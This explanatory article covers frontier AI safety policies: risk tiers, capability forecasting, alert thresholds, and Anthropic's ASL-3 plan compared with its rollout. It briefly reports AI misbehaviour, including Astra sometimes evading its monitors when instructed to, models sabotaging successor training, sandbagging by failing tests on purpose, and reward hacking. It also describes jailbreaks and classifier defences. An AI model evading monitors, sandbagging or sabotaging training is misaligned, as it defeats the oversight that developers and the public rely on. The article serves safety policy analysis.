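# Planning safety measures for high-risk AI models in advance, and adding to them when they fall short

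## What risk tiers and pre-planned mitigations are

Companies that build advanced AI models sort the models into risk tiers by how much harm their abilities could enable, and decide ahead of time what protection each tier needs. OpenAI has tiers named High and Critical, Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, and Anthropic has long used AI Safety Levels. A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. A pre-planned mitigation is one that a developer chooses for a tier before any model has reached that tier, as Anthropic did in October 2024 for its third level.

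Companies publish these plans under titles such as *Responsible Scaling Policy* and *Preparedness Framework*. A common general name for them is "frontier safety policies", where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day.

### How one model can be both useful and dangerous

Unlike a nuclear reactor, which is designed for one purpose, a large AI model picks up knowledge and skills across many subjects, and anyone with access to the model can use them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives the usual example in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Abilities in biology that help to discover drugs could also make it easier to develop a biological weapon. The same problem arises in computer security, because defenders and attackers both start by finding flaws. A developer can seldom remove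 the dangerous ability without losing much of the useful one, so the policies rely heavily on controlling who can use an ability and for what.

Frontier safety policies cover only a few of the harms AI can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they suit risks where the model adds something a search engine does not, there is a credible path to harm, and the harm would be severe and widespread and could happen too fast to undo. Anthropic (2023) gave a rough scale for such harm, for example thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Other company rules cover most everyday misuse.

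Biological and chemical weapons are the danger that the policies cover most often. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and eleven of them cover one or both. The worry is uplift, which is how much using the model increases a person's chance of causing harm. Most of the policies also cover cyberattacks, in which a model might find security flaws and write the code to exploit them.

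About half cover automated AI research. A model that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up progress so much that the other dangers arrive before anyone is ready for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats this threshold as crossed if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. The last of the main risks is loss of control, which can occur without a malicious user. The model itself acts against the intentions of the people who run it, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor.

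### The if-then rule

Each tier begins at a capability threshold, the ability that puts a model in that tier. The basic rule is an if-then statement: if a model reaches the threshold, then the mitigations for that tier must be in place before anyone uses the model. If they are not ready or do not work well enough, the developer waits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a strict version of this rule, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

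OpenAI's thresholds for biology and chemistry, which METR reproduces, show how the tiers increase in severity. A model is High if it gives meaningful help to a novice with only basic technical training in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and produce a biological threat from start to finish without a person. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, because it could do harm from inside the company.

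*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes capability as a proxy for risk, meaning that developers presume the risk is unacceptable above a capability threshold unless protective measures are in place. The proxy is convenient because a company can test what a model does far more easily than it can count the people who would misuse it. But it is also imprecise, since reasonable observers can disagree about when help to a novice becomes "meaningful", and critics whom Pistillo cites say that thresholds worded this way make poor triggers.

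Good mitigations take time to build, and planning ahead lets a company start early. It also constrains the company a little, since the requirement is written down before there is a finished model to sell. Anthropic counts this pressure on its own organisation among the successes of its policy.

A pre-planned mitigation may be a particular filter or access rule, or only a standard that the developer intends to meet. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves room to choose the specific mitigations once a model has reached a level, and Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it could not yet give highly specific detail about what future models would need. When the planned measures prove too weak, the developer has to strengthen them or add others.

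### An example: OpenAI's Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model belongs in the Critical tier for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them. It also belongs there if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

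OpenAI then ran more tests, and Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of that material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. By 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that the model met the threshold.

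That conclusion triggered the "then" half of the rule. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. In tests with cyber jailbreaks (inputs designed to get help the safeguards should block), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop a task partway through and limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers. It released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

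The case is good evidence that the rule can change what a company does. It is much weaker evidence that the protections were strong enough, because OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the protections sufficient.

### The kinds of mitigation

Safeguards are mitigations against misuse by users, though some companies use the word for every kind of mitigation. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. A classifier is a separate model that checks prompts or outputs and blocks or flags dangerous ones. Access rules determine who may use which abilities, so a trusted biologist can get answers that an anonymous account cannot.

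A jailbreak can defeat any of these. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on most dangerous questions, because an attacker needs to find only one. Developers search for such weaknesses by red-teaming, or making authorised attempts to defeat a mitigation. Anthropic also runs bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses.

Classifiers and access rules protect only the copy of a model that its developer runs. Anyone who copies the model weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without those protections. The second kind of mitigation is therefore security for the weights, which eleven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include. As models improve, developers have to plan for stronger thieves, up to and including states.

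Alignment and monitoring deal with the model's own conduct. Alignment training aims to make a model behave as its developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight. Monitoring is meant to catch cases where it does not. The monitoring system in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity and passes possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. This takes a lot of extra computing, which OpenAI put at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored.

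Monitoring can also miss things. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. Developers therefore layer their mitigations, so that one may catch what another misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers for each stage of a model's life: contained environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

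### Capability and residual risk

Developers distinguish a model's raw capability from its residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigations, because adding a classifier, for example, doesn't reduce what the model knows about biology. Google first assesses inherent risk, which covers what the model could contribute to without mitigations, and then residual risk. Two models with the same abilities can have very different residual risks if one is protected by classifiers and account checks and the other has weights that anyone can download.

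Crossing a capability threshold therefore does not determine whether a developer may release a model. That depends on a risk acceptance criterion, a rule set beforehand for how much residual risk is tolerable. The published criteria are mostly qualitative. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google asks whether the residual risk has been reduced to an acceptable level and, for misuse, considers marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already make possible.

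Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from records of how frequently components have failed. AI developers have few such records, and the Frontier Model Forum describes their estimates as more qualitative, with many of the existing numbers based on expert opinion. Errors are likely, so a careful developer allows for them. It can keep a safety margin by holding estimated risk some distance below the acceptable level. It can also set an alert threshold, a test result below the capability threshold, so that it has time to prepare when a model reaches the alert level.

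A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google draws on one when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results. OpenAI said it was still building towards full safety cases.

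### Where the policies came from

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September of that year. OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in 2024.

The idea became an international promise in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in South Korea. They said they would assess the risks of their models, define thresholds at which those risks would be unacceptable without mitigation, and identify and apply the mitigations. According to Pistillo, they had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their policies. Seventeen Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments in 2024.

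Four more companies later joined the Seoul group, bringing it to twenty. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. So at least eight signatories had no policy on METR's list ten months after the deadline. All twelve policies describe mitigations for released models, but nine set conditions for halting a release and only eight for halting development.

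Legislators have since adopted the same structure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has its signatories define risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how its practices meet such requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

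The three best-known policies have changed a good deal since their first editions:

- Anthropic's reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026 and, since a rewrite that February, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.
- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, from April of that year, and covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement; in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to bring in its newer safeguards for training.
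- Google's reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, with a new set of Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that may appear below the critical ones.

A policy of this kind sets up a cycle. The developer predicts when a model will reach the next tier, plans the mitigations and sets the level of residual risk it will accept. It then tests whether the mitigations keep the risk within that level. If they do not, the developer fixes them or holds the model back.

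## Predicting when a model will reach a higher tier

Because mitigations can take months to build, developers try to estimate a model's abilities early. Before training, they can extrapolate from smaller models and from the computation they plan to use. During training, they can test unfinished versions. They also follow trends in test scores and ask experts. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice have to estimate when their models will reach higher tiers.

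### Computation and smaller models

Before training a model, developers can predict its loss (its average error in predicting text) quite well. They use scaling laws, which are formulas that relate loss to the size of the model and the amount of data and computation. Specific abilities are much harder to predict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, notes that some abilities appear abruptly, which makes this kind of extrapolation fail. A developer may accurately predict the next model's loss and still not know whether the model will be able to troubleshoot a virology experiment.

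Training computation is still useful as a rough early signal because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls it an imperfect proxy because more computation doesn't always mean more risk.

Some researchers are trying to predict when an ability will appear during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a forecasting rule that was fixed in advance and then scored once, on ten new training runs of a previously unused configuration. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten. The rule also gave no false alarms on 18 runs in which the researchers had deliberately prevented the ability from forming. The test was careful but small, since a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 15% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of giving no false alarms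 on 18 such runs.

### Tests on unfinished versions

A developer can test a model during training by using saved versions called checkpoints. Google assesses various checkpoints after post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds. It looks at the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores, and may also run short versions of its tests for dangerous abilities.

Researchers can also look for warning signs inside the model, because the internal mechanism behind an ability sometimes forms before the ability shows up in behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* covers a method that uses measurements from training to predict reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring instead of doing the task. Given one case that leads to reward hacking and one that does not, the method ranked them correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

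The most direct evidence of uplift comes from trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model, but these can take months, and new models come out much faster than that. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes training a statistical model on past trials, so that developers can estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. They would run human trials only as spot checks or when the estimate passes a preset level. The proposal works only if benchmark scores predict real uplift.

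### Trends in task length

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates it from more than a hundred software tasks.

For each AI model, METR fits a curve with two parameters. The first, h, is the 50% time horizon, and the second, β, is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p:

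time horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 80%, the bracket equals one quarter. If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 and 45 minutes when β is 0.5. Two models with the same h can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they finish long tasks, which matters when the threshold concerns an attack with many steps.

Forecasts extend the trend, so they depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the set of tasks, which cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The time horizon grows about 4.6-fold in a year at the old rate and about 6.9-fold at the new one. METR also corrected an error in its curve-fitting in March 2026.

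### How accurate forecasts have been

In a survey about AI progress in 2025, 421 people predicted the best scores that AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of the year. Many of them were early-career AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
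|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

This record is good overall, but the largest miss was in cybersecurity, one of the areas that safety policies cover. Some forecasts were too high rather than too low. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group had forecast a best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%.

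In the same survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats to High during 2025, and OpenAI did. Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so this result alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting. The forecasters' reasons are stronger evidence, since many had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help.

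Biology specialists made a clearer forecasting error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did it in April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the same test, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

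Forecasters then made the opposite mistake, overestimating how well novices with AI would do at practical laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to finish all three tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group.

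The trial used models from mid-2025, and it could easily have missed a modest effect because so few people in either group finished. But it shows the problem with forecasting from test scores. OpenAI and Google define their biology thresholds by how much a model helps a person with few skills or resources. Even if we could forecast a virology score perfectly, we still wouldn't know when a model will give that much help.

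Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey of 421 people and now works at METR, published predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The longest 50% time horizon METR had measured by then was just under five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, already above the long-run trend. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In a later post on the blog, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the longest time horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

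Longer-range forecasts also change. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. A developer that plans around a single date therefore takes a considerable risk.

### Scaling buffers

One way to allow for such errors is a scaling buffer, a safety margin measured in training computation. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that the tests were supposed to give a warning while a model still had about a sixth of the effective training computation of a dangerous one. "Effective" computation also counts improvements in training methods.

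The time this buffer provides depends on how fast effective computation grows. A sixfold increase takes about 15 months if computation doubles every six months, and less than eight months if it doubles every three.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observation and rough estimates because its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

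To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the problem itself, but its policy had promised a precise margin that the company did not know how to measure. The same update lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. A longer interval makes a reliable buffer more important, because a model can improve further between tests.

### Alert thresholds

An alert threshold is easier to use because it depends on test results the developer already has. Google's process, in its April 2026 framework, works as follows:

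1. Google runs "early warning evaluations" before it first releases a new frontier model. It also checks later versions for large gains in ability.
2. It tries to give the model suitable tools and enough computing time, so that the results reflect what users could get from it.
3. It compares the evidence with an alert threshold. Google sets this low enough to give warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.
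4. If the model reaches the alert threshold, internal and, where needed, outside experts assess how close it is to the critical level.
5. Google then draws up a response plan, which usually means applying mitigations. If the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, Google may change the alert threshold instead.

Google may also test more often or adjust its alerts if progress speeds up. It can reasonably move an alert that a model has already reached if the test turns out to be too easy, but it could also do so to avoid an inconvenient warning. The framework contains no numerical alert levels that an outsider could use to check for this.

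### An example of lead time

Suppose a developer measures a dangerous ability on a scale where the capability threshold is 100, and its newest model scores 25. Its models' scores have been doubling every four months. Reaching 100 takes two more doublings, so the developer expects a model to cross the threshold in eight months.

The mitigation takes five months to build, and the developer tests every two months. If the developer waits for the next test before starting work, it may lose two months. It therefore needs to allow seven months in all, and the plan works with one month to spare.

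Now suppose the score is actually doubling every three months. The model reaches 100 in six months, a month before the mitigation is ready. The developer must start before the next test, build faster or hold the model back. Monthly testing would cut the time the developer needs to six months, which leaves no slack.

The same arithmetic gives the alert threshold, which has to be at least seven months of growth below 100. That means a score no higher than about 30 with a four-month doubling time, or about 20 with a three-month doubling time. The model at 25 is below the threshold on the slower forecast but already past it on the faster one.

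The change in this example cuts the doubling time by a quarter. In January 2026, METR cut its own estimate by about a fifth, so errors of about this size do happen.

### Why tests can miss dangerous abilities

All these methods assume that test scores accurately measure what a model can do, but a model can often do more than it shows in a test. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance, for example by giving it tools, letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the chance that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. Outsiders may also find better techniques after a model's release and show that a score that had looked safe was too low.

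Benchmarks also become saturated. Once models solve nearly every task, the test cannot distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. By early 2026, METR had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. Planned Obsolescence notes that the 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer with an alert threshold at 20 hours could not have known whether the model had passed it.

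A model might also behave differently or hide what it can do if it recognises that it is being tested. Google tests its models for situational awareness (working out the details of their own circumstances) and stealth (getting around oversight), which would both make this easier. In August 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. However, a model with enough of both abilities could fail these tests on purpose.

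### Treating a threshold as reached

Because of these weaknesses, a low score does not prove that a model is safe. Developers have therefore treated a threshold as reached when they could not rule out that the model had reached it, as Anthropic did when it activated its third-level protections in May 2025.

The argument for precaution is that one mistake would do much more harm than the other. A developer that wrongly treats a harmless model as dangerous spends money on unnecessary safeguards and blocks some legitimate biologists. One that makes the opposite mistake releases a dangerous model without protection. If the second mistake is 99 times as harmful as the first, precaution is the better choice whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1%. Nobody knows the real ratio, but for a possible mass-casualty attack it is probably large.

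#### OpenAI's ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks with many steps. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025), OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, a tier defined by meaningful help to novices. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help, but its earlier models were already close to the tier, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to reach it.

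The test results were mixed:

- On 350 questions about virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the human average of 40%.
- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it had the best score of any model tested but remained below the median expert's 42%.
- On questions about practical knowledge that is seldom written down, all the models beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert, at 63%, and none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.
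- On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, ran this test.

Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts also spent three to five hours each with a version trained not to refuse. They thought it could greatly help people who already had some laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

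Some of the scores are hard to interpret. An agent that can search the web may find the answers to a test instead of working them out, which inflates its score. During part of SecureBio's testing, the agent began answering after a single short reasoning step, and its scores fell below o3's. The evidence therefore contained errors in both directions, and OpenAI had to make a judgement. OpenAI has acknowledged in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments depend on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a biological weapon.

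An outside review, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, found that the agent performed much like o3 on these tests. It noted that OpenAI was for the first time calling a system safe because of its safeguards rather than because the model lacked dangerous abilities. Treating models as High began as a precaution and has since become normal. In its *GPT-5.6 August update* (2026), OpenAI treated the new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

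#### Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Two weeks after the ChatGPT agent decision, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for CBRN weapons. A model reaches the critical level above that alert if it significantly helps someone with few resources and so substantially increases their ability to cause mass casualties. Google ran its full set of evaluations because Google DeepMind's framework at the time called for testing any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability.

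According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model beat its predecessors on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry benchmark the company reported. Its answers to open-ended questions were often more detailed but did not consistently get a user past all the main obstacles. Most of the decisive evidence came from 15 experts, eight from Google and seven from outside, who worked through attack scenarios. They estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Outside testers found inconsistencies and mistakes that only an expert would notice.

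Google said it needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. It released the model anyway, with mitigations that included monitoring, action against abusive accounts and measures to block dangerous answers. An internal council reviewed the safety case before launch.

The cybersecurity results show that an alert does not always mean the critical level is close. Deep Think reached the alert for cyberattack assistance, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had earlier. But it solved only 3 of 13 hard challenges in one set and 4 of 12 in another, so Google concluded that it was below the critical level. The company kept mitigations in place and tested more often.

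The important date for planning is therefore when a developer can no longer rule out that a model has reached a threshold, which may be well before a model clearly crosses it. That date is also harder to forecast, because it depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. In February 2026, Anthropic said its threshold for automated AI research was increasingly difficult to rule out, even though it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below it.

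## What the advance plans contain, and how one was carried out

Once a developer can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, it needs mitigations that are ready to switch on. Anthropic published its plan for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections on 15 October 2024. Seven months later it switched them on for a new model, Claude Opus 4, and described them in a report. Outsiders can therefore compare the plan with what the company did.

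The plan described how Anthropic expected to meet the ASL-3 standards for deployment and security, and Anthropic called it "non-binding". The binding requirements were in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which came out the same day and was less detailed than the previous version. Anthropic explained in the changelog that it had replaced specific safeguards with overall standards so that it could adapt as it learned more. The deployment standard requires protections that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability, and the security standard requires the company to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal the weights.

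### The four layers against misuse

The plan had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, delayed monitoring and rapid response to jailbreaks. They mainly targeted people who need help over a long period. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains, drawing on biosecurity experts, that making a weapon of this kind takes a lot of knowledge and skill and often fails, and that a model could contribute mostly by helping repeatedly. Blocking a single fact that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin, matters much less.

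Under the plan's access controls, the general public would get the standard safeguards, while a partner with unusual needs, such as a safety tester, could ask for adjusted ones. Anthropic would first examine how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial its work would be. These controls stop few attackers by themselves, since most attackers can open an ordinary account. They help mainly by allowing stricter safeguards elsewhere with less disruption to legitimate work. If a vaccine researcher has another way to get answers, a developer can block more biology questions from everyone else.

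Real-time classifiers catch dangerous requests that the model's refusal training has failed to stop. The output classifier updates its score with each token (a word or part of a word), so it can cut off an answer partway through. It has to be fast and use fairly little compute because it runs while the user waits, and this limits how deeply it can examine a conversation.

Delayed monitoring looks for what the real-time classifiers missed. Because no user is waiting, it can use much more computing on each suspicious case. Anthropic gave the example of a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, scanning text quickly and passing anything suspicious to the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The user may already have the answer by then, but the monitoring can still reveal a working jailbreak before the user finishes a project that takes months.

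In the rapid response layer, staff then retrain the classifiers and test them against the new jailbreak. If they cannot fix the problem at once, they can change the model's prompting to reinforce its limits, and human reviewers handle unclear cases. This layer cannot stop the first successful attack, but it can prevent later attacks that use the same method.

Long projects are easier to catch, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an attacker needs 20 useful conversations, and delayed monitoring has a 20% chance of detecting each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets through all 20 undetected only about 1% of the time (0.8 to the power of 20).

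In practice they are not independent, because a disguise that hides one conversation may hide all of them, and the classifiers in different layers may have the same blind spots. Bug bounties and outside red-teaming help because people can find attacks that every classifier misses.

### The security list

None of the four layers restricts a thief who copies the weights, so Anthropic also listed 17 areas of security control. Many of the measures were already in place. The list ranged from ordinary practices, such as keeping laptops up to date, to searching offices for hidden surveillance equipment and using fake model weights as bait for intruders.

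The most important measures restricted access to the model weights themselves. No employee was to have permanent, highly privileged access. Anyone who needed the weights would get temporary access after using a physical security device, giving a reason and getting another employee's approval. Other measures dealt with indirect routes to the weights, for example by allowing only approved software on company devices and checking outside code before using it.

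Some of these controls are specific enough for an auditor to test. Others, such as monitoring the software inventory "regularly", could be met with almost any level of effort. Anthropic kept the descriptions general to avoid helping attackers. That is a reasonable concern, but general descriptions mean the public can check security plans less closely than plans for classifiers.

### Why Anthropic acted without proof

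Anthropic decided to use ASL-3 before it had the evidence about Opus 4. Its earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2, but it had improved on test tasks related to biological weapons. After launching that model, Anthropic decided to give its next top model the stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted to be prepared before the protections became compulsory and to start improving them early.

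Opus 4 then did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tests. Some outside red-teamers also reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold of significantly helping people with basic technical training to make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

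Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. It also had to check whether Opus 4 needed the fourth level, and concluded that it did not. Claude Sonnet 4, which came out alongside Opus 4, had improved less, and Anthropic released it at the second level.

Deciding early probably made the launch easier, because nobody had to settle an ambiguous test result before Anthropic could release the finished model. The choice was also reversible, since Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to the older protections if further testing showed they were enough.

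### What matched the plan

All four layers were in place in May 2025, along with the main controls on the weights. The table compares the two documents.

| Measure | Plan, October 2024 | In place, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Adjusted safeguards for partners that pass vetting | Exemptions from some classifier blocks for vetted organisations, with continued monitoring |
| Real-time classifiers | Checks on prompts and outputs | In place, but only for biological weapons |
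| Delayed monitoring | Closer analysis after the conversation | In place, subject to privacy and data-retention limits |
| Rapid response | Fast repair of new jailbreaks | In place, with repairs expected within days to weeks |
| Access to weights | Approval from more than one person, for a limited time | A physical key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, with automatic expiry |
| Approved software only | Required on every staff device | In place on company devices |
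| Limits on outgoing data | Not listed | Preliminary version in place |

The plan did not cover how Anthropic would build the classifiers. Anthropic first wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses of its models into three groups: prohibited, possibly acceptable but related to the threat, and clearly acceptable. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained language models on them to block harmful conversations and allow the rest. The middle group matters because a classifier trained only on obvious cases may block conversations about ordinary biology.

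Anthropic expected that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". Red-teamers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which the company said it had identified fixes. The company was also still reducing the number of exceptions to its security controls. So a measure described as "in place" was running, but had not necessarily been shown to be strong enough.

### What Anthropic narrowed

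The October plan was for safeguards against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At launch, the real-time classifiers covered only biological weapons, which Anthropic disclosed in a footnote. It was considering extending them to some of the other three categories, which were still covered by ordinary refusal training.

The capability threshold covered all four kinds of weapon, and the standard called for robustness against misuse of that whole ability. Because the classifier was limited to biology, the model lacked the layer for chemical weapons that Anthropic described as central to its ASL-3 deployment protections. There is still a good case for starting with biology, since a single biological attack could spread and a narrower classifier blocks fewer harmless questions.

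The second change concerned theft by employees. Before May 2025, the security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning capable employees working under a foreign state's influence. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was involved. The term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill.

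Anthropic argued that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said that a universal jailbreak is more likely to lead to this than theft of the weights, which few employees could carry out. For its threshold on automated AI research, it argued that the main danger was sabotage by the AI itself, which generally does not depend on theft.

A theft of the weights could do more lasting damage than a jailbreak, though the argument about likelihood is plausible. Anthropic can repair a jailbreak within weeks, but nobody can recall the weights once an employee leaks them online. Anthropic wrote in its activation report that stolen weights could give attackers the persistent, unrestricted access that its threat model involves.

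Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it had to meet it, which also weakened the standard as an advance commitment. The company might still have met the older version. Its new two-person approval system, for example, makes theft harder for the employees whom the standard now excludes.

### What Anthropic added

In its report, Anthropic described more than 100 new security controls. One, which it considered more unusual and experimental than the rest, limits how quickly data can leave the secure systems that hold the model weights. Because the weights are such large files, the limit gives defenders time to notice a theft.

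If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second, but would need more than nine days at ten megabits per second. Anthropic's limits were still preliminary in May 2025, and it expected to take time to lower them enough to make undetected theft very difficult. Setting them up helped immediately, though, because staff had to work out how data was leaving the company's systems.

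Anthropic also hired specialist firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It developed its rapid response further by having a language model generate many variations of a newly found attack, which staff could use to train a classifier. The company's research found that this worked better against attacks similar to the original than against unfamiliar ones.

### Google's and OpenAI's plans

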